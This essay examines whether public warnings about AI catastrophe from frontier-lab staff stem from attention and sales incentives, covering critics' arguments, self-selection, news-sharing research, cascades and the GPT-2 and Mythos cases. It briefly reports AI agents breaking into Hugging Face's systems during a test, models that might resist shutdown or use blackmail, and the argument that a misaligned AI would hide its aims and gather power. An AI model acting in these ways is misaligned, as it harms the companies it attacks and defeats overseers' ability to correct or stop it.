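# Is AI safety concern driven by attention incentives and the "Manhattan Project" self-image of AI developers?

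## The accusation and what it would have to show

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a warning is a public statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, human extinction or loss of human control. Academics, politicians and campaigners all issue warnings, but many of the best-known ones come from people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. It is odd for a company's staff to say publicly that their product might kill everyone, and critics argue that they do so because they gain something by it. This is a motive explanation, meaning one that appeals to what speakers gain rather than to the evidence they have.

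Most warnings start from the fact that developers train a modern AI system on data instead of writing out its behaviour by hand, so they cannot be sure what it has learned to aim at. A system with an aim they did not intend will get further if nobody corrects it or switches it off, which gives it a reason to hide the aim and to gather money, computing power and influence. If it is also much more capable than people are, nobody may be able to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to make these systems do what people intend, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

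The dispute is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 and, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave "malicious applications" as its reason for holding back the full model. By March, KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) was discussing accusations that the company was after hype. Two open letters followed in 2023, one calling for a pause in AI development and one about extinction. In 2024 OpenAI lost several safety researchers, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, and in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left saying that the world was in "peril". NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) groups Alex Turner's exit from Google DeepMind with these departures, though Turner left over a Pentagon contract. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to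 slow automated AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Within days, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), chief executives of frontier labs were calling for a slowdown, and TIME had a cover story on the alarm, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026).

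People often run the two letters of 2023 together, but a motive explanation fits one of them much better than the other. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on March 22, the signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. The letter has 31,810 signatures, and its complaints include propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. This was a demand made of the labs, and an expensive one. (A critic can still point out that Elon Musk, who signed, announced an AI company of his own that July.)

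The second letter, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023), was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. A cynic could make a much stronger case from this letter than from the first, because it commits an executive to nothing in particular and ranks the danger of his product with that of nuclear war.

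### The case for a motive

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the possible gains in the Halloween issue of its newsletter, The Batch (2024), on October 30 of that year. In his letter to readers, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he counts five direct incentives:

- Companies that train large models have pushed governments to place heavy regulatory burdens on their competitors, including those who release their models openly.
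- A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to interest investors, on the reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Fear is a cheap way to get people talking about you or your company. This is an attention incentive, the reward in audience, status or income that a speaker gets for a statement many people notice.
- The speaker can play saviour, as the company whose product is the safe one or the legislator who will pass the law that others neglect.
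- Someone who persuades lawmakers to put compliance duties on AI developers can then sell those developers help with complying. Ng sees this conflict of interest in a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California.

He adds that praise for a mild warning can encourage a speaker to make a stronger one.

These gains differ from person to person. A lab's chief executive could benefit from nearly everything on the list, while a professor with no company gets attention and perhaps the role of saviour. An explanation based on motive may therefore hold for Altman but not for Hinton, so a critic has to make the case for each speaker separately.

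Ng more or less concedes this, writing that it is hard to guess what motivates any specific person and that arguments on substance carry the most weight. A year earlier, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he had argued on substance that AI was unlikely to cause extinction and that talk of it was scaring young people away from the field. He declares an interest as a strong supporter of open source, but does not mention that his company makes its living by teaching AI to people who want to enter the field. Sceptics such as Ng therefore also have a stake, meaning a financial or career interest in whether people believe a claim about AI.

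Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, name some gains that Ng leaves out. Talk of extinction helps labs recruit because it makes the work sound important. It also brings the media revenue and credibility, since people tend to take pessimists for intelligent and optimists for naive. None of this requires anyone to scheme. Bristow et al. argue that well-meaning academics who talk about existential risk can promote corporate interests without intending to.

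By the spring of 2026 the accusation had become common. The New Republic published *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* in May, months before Coxon resigned. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this kind of doomsaying "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report on how its trucks might burst into flames, and saying it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

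Richard Seymour makes the most developed version of the accusation in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Insiders who say that their product could end humanity are also saying that their work matters more than anyone else's and deserves enormous investment. The warning also serves to justify the work, on the grounds that careless people will build the technology if conscientious people do not. In Seymour's phrase, "the risk is the justification". He also complains, as Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises, that unfounded threats distract opponents and regulators from harms already under way, such as pressure on wages, data centres' use of water and energy, and fraud.

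Yet Seymour accuses neither Coxon nor Hubinger of lying. He says he does not doubt their good faith.

Part of Seymour's case is not about motives. He argues that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, and that people who warn about AI start by using "goals" to describe regular behaviour and end up treating them as real causes. Whether he is right, and so whether the warnings he has in mind fail, does not depend on who profits from them. The point about goals may also settle little. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Seymour replies, in Internazionale's summary, that the testers had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions, so the programs did what people had set them up to do. That may be so, but the break-in was the same for Hugging Face whether or not the programs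 had goals.

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The communication scholar Michael Serazio replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that it can be both alarmist and an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. Serazio reasons that companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that customers will assume a machine able to wipe out civilisation can also handle routine work such as email. He concludes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

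Those last three words are a large concession. If the intention does not matter, Serazio is describing an effect of the warnings and no longer explaining why people issue them. The effect may well be real. But umbrella shops gain from forecasts of rain without driving meteorology, though it would be fair to look harder at a forecaster paid by an umbrella maker.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, rejects the accusation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He divides it into three versions, in which labs raise safety concerns to hype their product, to distract people from nearer harms, or to achieve regulatory capture, meaning that they shape the rules that bind them to keep competitors out. He calls all three "clearly false". He argues that AI experts with no tie to the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the company leaders who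 warn about AI were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander argues against the idea of a plot, but neither Seymour nor Serazio alleges one. A reader could accept all three of his claims and still agree with Serazio that the warnings help to sell AI.

### Four claims inside "driven by"

To say that incentives drive the alarm is to make a causal claim. Take the incentives away, it implies, and people would warn less often, or more mildly, or to a smaller audience. Showing that somebody benefits does not establish that. And the causal claim comes in at least four versions, which need different evidence:

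1. Incentives created the belief that AI is this dangerous.
2. People say that AI is this dangerous without believing it.
3. People who believe it are the ones who choose to speak.
4. Alarming statements travel further than calm ones.

Only the charge that people say what they do not believe requires any insincerity.

The first possibility is that incentives created the belief. Someone whose job, friends and standing all depend on AI being momentous has reasons to believe that it is, and may come to do so without noticing. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that something like this has happened to the whole industry. In its account, the industry's leaders cultivated a myth of super-smart men who create what the rest of us cannot comprehend, and now seem to believe the myth themselves, including the part about danger. Critics say much the same of developers who compare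 themselves to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

This version would be weakened if the belief came before the incentive, outlasted it, or was just as common among people who never had it. Its defenders also have to say which way the incentive pushes, which is less obvious than they tend to assume. An engineer with shares in Anthropic has a reason to think AI is powerful, but she has at least as good a reason to think it is safe, since few people like to believe that their salary comes from endangering their children. A critic may cite Marks's statement that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", because senior staff usually have more money and pride tied up in the company. But senior staff also tend to see more of what the models do, so both accounts predict this pattern and it does not help to choose between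 them.

The charge of insincerity is cruder and, in principle, easier to test. Emails in which executives laughed about the risk would support it, while private statements that match the public ones would count against it. A costly signal, meaning an act too expensive for an insincere person to imitate, such as giving up a fortune in shares, would also count against it. Coxon's assurance that he was not marketing anything is weak evidence, because a marketer would say the same. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale is only slightly better evidence. According to NDTV, 94 of its 335 pages consist of warnings, including one about an existential threat to humanity. The risk of lawsuits for misleading investors is a reason to take those pages seriously, but it also leads companies to list every danger they can identify.

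Another objection is that warning of catastrophe is a bad way to sell a product. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), compares the labs to a door-to-door salesman whose microwave oven paralyses its owners and carries a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Newport makes nearly the same joke with his burning trucks. If the pitch is as absurd as both men find it, that is some evidence that it isn't calculated, at least when the audience is the general public. Investors may hear it differently. Few of the critics rely on the claim that the warnings are insincere anyway. Ng comes closest when he says entrepreneurs used danger to excite investors, but he speaks only of "a few".

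Self-selection can mislead the public even when every speaker is honest and no incentive has changed anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 AI researchers and 100 of them think extinction is a serious prospect. Half of those 100 speak out, since people who expect a disaster usually want to tell others. Of the remaining 900, one in fifty explains publicly that he is not very worried. The public then hears from 50 alarmed researchers and 18 calm ones, and concludes that nearly three-quarters of the field is alarmed when the true figure is a tenth. Incentives affect who speaks, because more of the alarmed researchers will choose to do so if warnings get more attention.

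A survey would count against this if it reached the researchers who stay silent and found them as worried as those who speak. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure, above 10 percent, covers a single decade, while the survey question set no deadline, so he is a good deal more worried than the typical respondent. Self-selection would produce roughly this gap, but the survey results also mean that the concern is not confined to people who speak publicly about it. Surveys are subject to self-selection too, because worried people may be more willing to fill them in. The 1,300 signatures of July 2026 are harder to interpret, because nobody knows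 how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign.

Selection can also make alarm about AI seem less common than it is. Some of the people who fear the technology most will never take a job at a frontier lab, and an employee waiting for shares may keep his worries to himself.

Amplification happens after people have spoken, when some statements reach far more people than others. If each alarmed statement in the invented example reaches ten times as many people as each calm one, alarm makes up about 97 percent of what the audience hears. The incentive in this case belongs mostly to editors, platforms and readers, and the speakers may be entirely sincere. It would be evidence against amplification if alarming and reassuring statements by similar speakers had the same reach, or if coverage rose and fell with events and hardly at all with tone.

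Coxon's resignation is a slightly awkward example of amplification, though it looks like a perfect one. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that others had already said versions of the same thing without the same result. Those earlier warnings were alarming too, so alarm alone cannot explain why Coxon's spread. By September 2026, AI companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into real businesses during tests, and colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed what he said. The writer in Prospect suggests that his posts may have been the final straw after a long build-up of unease about how fast AI was advancing.

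## Why alarming statements reach more people

Before a statement about AI reaches most of its audience, a writer gives it a headline, readers decide whether to click on it or share it, software selects who sees it next, and other writers notice how well it did. Even a mild preference for alarm at one of these stages would change what the public hears.

Headlines matter more than they used to. People once bought a whole newspaper, but on social media they come across articles one at a time, so publishers now have to win readers for each article separately, as *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) points out. Publishers can also measure which wording works. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) explains that editors at Upworthy, a website that grew very fast in the early 2010s because of its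 headlines, commonly had to propose 25 for a story. The site showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. If frightening headlines get more clicks, an editor who keeps the winners will fill the front page with them, even without wanting to frighten anyone.

Some of the people who click on an article will share it, and the platform's ranking algorithm can then use their reactions to decide what each user sees first. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* uses a model in which people share moral and emotional posts to show which group they belong to, such posts attract attention, and likes and algorithms magnify both tendencies. Platforms can also use their algorithms to limit what spreads. In November 2016, Facebook announced a change to its algorithm to curb clickbait, the headline style that Upworthy and its contemporaries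 had developed through testing.

In the last stage, journalists who see their negative articles spread further may write more of them, so that even people who never use social media get gloomier news. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

### Clicking and sharing

Robertson and colleagues studied what makes people click, using headline experiments that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Their main analysis covers 12,448 experiments and 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy showed to visitors more than 205 million times. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so differences in clicks had to come from the wording rather than the news. The researchers used a standard word list to count negative words, the most common of which were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average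 length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, while each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent.

Negative words in headlines do attract more readers, but the effect is small. On average, 1.39 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. One more negative word would raise that rate by 2.3 percent, to about 1.42 percent, or three extra readers for every 10,000 people. That would matter to an editor with millions of visitors, but it would not turn a minority opinion into the dominant one.

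Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear would raise clicks, but these words lowered them, which is evidence against the idea that alarming headlines attract more readers. Sadness raised clicks, anger had no clear effect, and moral language lowered them. A headline about machines killing everyone presumably contains a lot of fear, so on this evidence it may get fewer clicks than a sad one. The evidence is limited, since Upworthy sold itself as a source of positive news and its readers may not be typical. Robertson and colleagues also point out that clicking is private while sharing is public, and that people share partly with an eye to what others will think of them. Fear and anger could therefore matter more for sharing than for clicking.

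Watson and colleagues counted how often people posted links on Facebook and Twitter to 95,282 articles that the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post published between 2019 and 2021. Negative articles got 91 percent more shares. The gap was 98 percent on Facebook and 34 percent on Twitter, and counting retweets raised the Twitter gap to 61 percent.

These numbers are much bigger than Upworthy's, but they come from observation, not from an experiment that randomly assigned negative and positive versions of the same news. Negative articles often report that something important has gone wrong, and people may share them for that reason, as they would a flood warning. Watson and colleagues still found the gap after controlling for topic and other features of the articles, but those controls cannot measure how much an event matters. Earlier research was also mixed.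 Among Dutch news articles, positivity was the stronger predictor of sharing, and positive New York Times articles were more likely to make the paper's most-emailed list.

*How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) is a little closer to AI because it deals with worry about technology. It found that posts expressing more anxiety drew more engagement when they were about privacy risks, and hardly any more when they were about everyday topics. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that anxiety attracts attention mainly when readers already think there is something to be anxious about.

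### Words like "evil" and "shame"

Many warnings about AI also accuse somebody. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives", for example, blames two companies. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) examined such language in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. It counted "moral-emotional" words, which carry both moral judgement and emotion. *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) gives "evil", "punish" and "shame" as examples. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets on average (19 percent for gun control, 17 percent for same-sex marriage and 24 percent for climate change).

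Whether negative or positive wording spread further depended on the topic. Tweets about same-sex marriage got fewer retweets when their moral-emotional words were negative and many more when they were positive. On climate change, retweets rose with negative words instead, by 31 percent for each one. Climate change is probably the best comparison for AI, since both debates centre on warnings about future harm, but one topic is not much to generalise from.

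Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that the effect exists. They reproduced the original result from the original data, then applied the method to six other sets of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19 and the #MeToo movement. In two of the six, tweets with more moral-emotional words were shared more. In one of those two, the link disappeared after they controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers. To show how easily such data produces spurious correlations, they counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. In five of the six sets, the letter counts predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did.

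Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a replication on 849,266 messages, committing to their method of analysis in advance. They found 15 percent more sharing per word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the average was 12 percent. Two of the four researchers had worked on the 2017 study, but the advance commitment limits how much that matters.

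The pooled result makes it hard to dismiss the correlation as a fluke of three topics, but it doesn't show that the words cause the sharing. A tweet that calls something evil may be about an event that would have spread in any wording. Upworthy's random assignment solves that problem for clicks, and there moral words made people less likely to click. An accusing tone probably goes with wider sharing, and may cause some of it.

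### How a fifth of the field can sound like most of it

Amplification multiplies any existing imbalance in who speaks. In a milder version of the invented field of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 are very worried. Of these, 20 percent speak publicly, compared with 5 percent of the rest, so each side has 40 speakers. Each worried statement reaches five times as many people as each calm one. If a calm statement counts as one unit of reach, the worried supply 200 of the 240 units. Without anyone lying, 20 percent of the researchers account for 83 percent of what the public hears.

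It helps to write this in odds:

odds in what people hear = odds in the field × ratio of speaking rates × ratio of reach

In the example, that is 1/4 × 4 × 5 = 5, or five to one. Dividing by the two ratios would recover the true split, but usually nobody knows what they are.

The factor of five for reach is the weakest figure here. If the ratio is 1.91, as Watson and colleagues measured for negative articles, the worried supply 66 percent of what people hear. If it is 1.023, the effect of one extra negative word at Upworthy, they supply 51 percent. The difference in who chooses to speak alone raises their share from 20 percent to 50. With realistic figures for reach, this self-selection could easily distort what people hear more than amplification does, although critics of alarm talk mostly about amplification.

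A small advantage can compound if it applies at every round of sharing. With a 20 percent advantage per round, a post would get about five times as many shares in the ninth round as a post without it. But most posts never get close to nine rounds. On each topic, at least 70 percent of the tweets that Brady, Wills and colleagues collected were never retweeted. Compounding would therefore matter mainly for the very few posts that spread very far.

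### Copying other people's alarm

People tend to judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim they hear often seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Lichtenberg applies this idea to Coxon's post, along with the related idea of an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy those who went before them and stop relying on their own judgement.

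An example with four people makes the second idea easier to follow. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and each person privately gets one hint about it. Each hint is right two times out of three. The four post their opinions in turn, and everyone can see the earlier posts. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by her own hint.

1. Ada's hint suggests that the danger is real, so she posts a warning.
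2. Ben's hint suggests the same, and he posts a warning too. Had his hint gone the other way, he would have been evenly balanced and would have posted something calm, so his warning tells everyone what his hint was.
3. Carla's hint suggests that the danger is imaginary. But she can work out that Ada and Ben both had hints on the other side, and two hints outweigh one. She posts a warning.
4. Dev knows that Carla would have posted a warning whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her post. He is where Carla was, and he posts a warning as well.

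Everyone after Dev is in the same position. Nobody has been foolish or dishonest, but by the thousandth warning, a thousand people seem to agree when the public evidence is still only Ada's and Ben's two hints.

The warning may well be true. The chance that the first two hints both point to danger is 4/9 if the danger is real and 1/9 if it is imaginary, so a cascade that begins this way is right four times out of five. But warnings after the second add no further evidence. Lichtenberg makes the same point about availability cascades, which can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and he concludes that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more credible than earlier ones.

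Cascades can also spread reassurance. If Ada and Ben had both received calming hints, Carla would have kept an alarming one to herself. Lichtenberg says that for years politicians mostly could not safely raise the idea of AI causing extinction. Some of that silence may have come from people who had doubts but took everyone else's calm as evidence that there was little danger.

A cascade also breaks easily when somebody has better information. A person whose evidence is right nine times out of ten should follow it even when Ada and Ben both disagree. This is a reason to distinguish the people who endorsed Coxon's warning from those who merely passed it on. Hubinger, Marks and their colleague Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate", had their own evidence about Anthropic before Coxon posted anything. Their support is stronger evidence than a few million strangers sharing the post,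 but weaker than three separate investigations would be, because they are colleagues who read the same internal documents and talk to each other. Coxon's post may also have changed what they were willing to say in public without changing what they believed.

### Three resignations, three audiences

Coxon's post drew far more views than those of people who left AI companies earlier. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, by Lichtenberg's figures, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and reached 142 million according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. These counts cover different lengths of time, and they measure how many times a post was shown, not how many people saw it (Lichtenberg at one point writes as if 100 million accounts had taken part). Correcting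 for these problems would not close the hundredfold gap between Coxon and Sharma.

Seniority doesn't explain the difference in reach, since Axios describes Coxon as a "low-level" employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, while Sharma led a research team. Readers' taste for bad news doesn't explain it either, because that taste was presumably the same in February as in September.

Coxon's wording may have helped the post spread. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about a company's priorities, while Coxon said that two companies were risking everyone's life. Axios, which had heard similar warnings for years from people including Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "tone and timing struck a nerve". But tone alone cannot explain the post's reach. In the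 original Twitter study, each moral-emotional word was associated with 20 percent more retweets. At that rate, a post would need about 25 additional moral-emotional words to get a hundred times the retweets. At the later average of 12 percent, it would need about 40.

The remaining possible explanation is timing, and Lichtenberg's main candidate is the backlash against data centres. Polls show that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not good to build them rapidly, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. People who already disliked the industry would have been more receptive to alarming statements about it. But anger about electricity bills is no particular reason to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and Sharma, who posted just as opinion was turning, got little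 benefit from the shift.

The events of the summer, above all the attack on Hugging Face, seem a better explanation. The warning was hypothetical when Leike left, but by the time Coxon posted, it had a news story to go with it, and Axios describes Washington as already "rattled" by the attack. Hubinger backed Coxon publicly, and within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz and several Democrats had expressed alarm. Alarm in both parties is unusual for a moral-emotional message, since Brady, Wills and colleagues found on two of their three topics that such language spreads better among people who share the author's politics than among people who don't.

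Luck probably also played a part. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can start because a few large accounts happened to share an early post, or because an algorithm promoted it at the right time. With three posts and half a dozen explanations, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Showing that alarming statements spread further than calm ones would require comparing these posts with reassuring resignation announcements, which are rare.

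### How much AI news is about extinction

If the media strongly favoured the most frightening claims, talk of extinction ought to fill the news about AI. Up to late 2024 it did not. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI that 168 outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 that reported some harm or risk, and then to sort those risks into categories. An article could fall into more than one. These are the shares for the six categories that the model could identify well enough to use:

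| Kind of risk | Share of articles that reported a harm or risk |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Less than 3 percent of all the AI articles mentioned existential risk. That figure overstates the coverage of human extinction, because the category also includes war and cyber conflict following a loss of control over AI. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported harms, more than three times as many as existential risks did. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones, at 9.1 percent against 6.8 percent.

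*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted coverage from six countries into a different set of categories, and socioeconomic and environmental risks ranked highest. Right-leaning American outlets concentrated on criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning ones concentrated on socioeconomic and environmental harm. An older Reuters Institute study of the British press, cited in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that more than half of the articles about AI were about new industry products, which suggests that British readers were more likely to see product news about AI than warnings.

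The 27-country figures have weaknesses. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls. They also checked a sample by hand and found that GPT-4o had plainly miscategorized about 15 percent of the items. Most importantly, they counted articles rather than readers. If articles about extinction drew five times the average audience, they would make up a much larger share of what people read than of what journalists wrote.

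Still, the figures suggest that the scariest claim doesn't always get the most coverage. A preference for negative news doesn't favour extinction over job losses, deepfakes or discrimination, which are also negative and much easier to illustrate with a real victim. Editors in those years had many alarming AI stories to choose from, and they mostly chose the ones about things that had already happened or soon might. If that is how they choose, the break-ins in the summer of 2026 would have changed the balance by giving them actual events to report. Axios says that in September the mainstream media were "lit up with horror stories about rogue or ruinous AI".

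### What commentators get out of it

People who write and talk about AI for a living have their own incentives to attract attention. A newsletter depends on subscriptions and a podcast on downloads, while a campaigning charity needs donors who think its problem is urgent. Publishers want books that stand out, and conference organisers and television producers invite guests with something striking to say. Alarming claims can help with all of these, and so can a reputation for debunking them.

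In 2023, New Lines Magazine applied this reasoning to Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It wrote that a cynic might say warnings of an AI apocalypse kept both men in the press and made them look like visionaries, but added that they might believe what they said. The incentive looks rather weak for Musk, who has never had much trouble getting press coverage. The Reuters Institute had found that 12 percent of British articles about AI mentioned him. Press attention would matter far more to an unknown writer with a new newsletter.

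The subject of AI may attract more attention than an alarming tone does. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) remark in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that entrepreneurs, journalists and others use the term "AI" to draw attention to their work. Someone who promises that AI will cure cancer draws on the same public curiosity as someone who predicts disaster.

Rewards can make commentary more alarming even if no commentator changes his mind. If alarming newsletters grow and calm ones close for lack of readers, the alarming ones will be left. Ng describes an escalation within one person, in which praise for a mild warning leads to a stronger one. After a few rounds, the speaker also feels obliged to stay consistent with what he has already said, which makes it hard to go back. Hendrix raised a similar question about social media in general in 2021, asking how far likes and retweets train people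 to use more moral-emotional language over time.

Some commentators surely do start with a mild warning, are soon rewarded with attention, and then make stronger statements. One could test for this by putting a commentator's statements in order and checking whether they grow stronger after applause or after new evidence, but audiences and AI capabilities have grown together since 2023, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some prominent cases don't fit the pattern. Geoffrey Hinton had already revised his view of how soon general AI might arrive when he left Google in May 2023, and he left so that he could talk about the risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky was worrying about AI on LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009, long before the subject offered anyone a large audience. But New Lines Magazine calls that forum a community that spent years obsessing over one thing, and praise from a few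 hundred people whose opinion you value may be a stronger incentive than a million views.

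## Danger as a sales pitch

A frightening statement about AI could earn a frontier lab far more than it earns a commentator's newsletter, because the lab sells the AI itself. In September 2026, three days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department called "existential risk".

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

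1. When a company warns that its AI could do enormous harm, people infer that the AI is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for powerful AI.
3. The companies know this.
4. That is why they warn.

Critics need evidence about what the companies intend as well as evidence about buyers, and they have much less evidence about intentions.

### Which dangers flatter a product

Danger makes a product look good only when the harm would come from something buyers want. A company that wants to test its own security will pay for a model that can break into any computer, because the skill that makes the model frightening also makes it useful. A model that disobeys its users is defective, like a car with bad brakes. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors AI models might "resist shutdown" or use "blackmail" to keep themselves running.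 A bank choosing software to handle its customers' accounts is unlikely to want a model that might do this.

Extinction warnings involve both kinds of danger, since the AI would have to be extremely capable and also pursue something nobody wanted. An investor may notice mostly the capability, and a customer mostly the disobedience. So people can infer from a warning that the product is powerful, or just as well that it doesn't work properly.

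Lee Vinsel criticised what he calls criti-hype, in which critics of technology accept a seller's account of how astonishing a product is and change only the verdict, from wonderful to terrible. This can spread the company's claims without its help. Suppose a start-up claims that its software can read shoppers' moods and steer what they buy. A critic who writes that this software will abolish free will helps the start-up sell it, even if she loathes the company, and especially if the software barely works.

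But this is criti-hype only if the start-up is exaggerating. If the software does what the company claims, the critic has reported something important. Anyone who dismisses AI warnings as criti-hype is therefore assuming that the systems are weaker than the warnings imply, and has to defend that assumption separately. Seymour also stretches the term by applying it to insiders, who have seen the systems for themselves. Vinsel had in mind outsiders who repeat a company's claims.

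### GPT-2, the danger that never arrived

Critics who accuse labs of using fear as marketing often start with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse. The columnist Parmy Olson writes in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that the release's only result was greater intrigue about what OpenAI was building.

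This criticism is fair. OpenAI suggested that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to publish, got a great deal of press, and then published it without any visible disaster. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post from late 2026, adds that Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. People who remember the episode have some reason to be slower to believe his next warning.

The GPT-2 case is weaker as evidence of a sales pitch. OpenAI was not selling the model, and within nine months it had released the full version for free. The publicity may have helped with investors (Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI that July), but the timing doesn't show that it led to the investment. OpenAI's fears were also about spam and fake news, which fall far short of catastrophe, and it admitted at the time that it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. Releasing a small version and watching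 for a few months is a sensible way to find out whether people will misuse something. OpenAI hadn't confidently predicted harm, so the absence of harm doesn't prove it wrong.

### Mythos, the danger that was also a product

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it called too dangerous for general release. It gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and set up a programme called Project Glasswing with technology firms to protect software infrastructure before Mythos became more widely available. The danger was that Mythos had found "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in several operating systems. An attacker who knew of such flaws might be able to shut systems down or take control of them.

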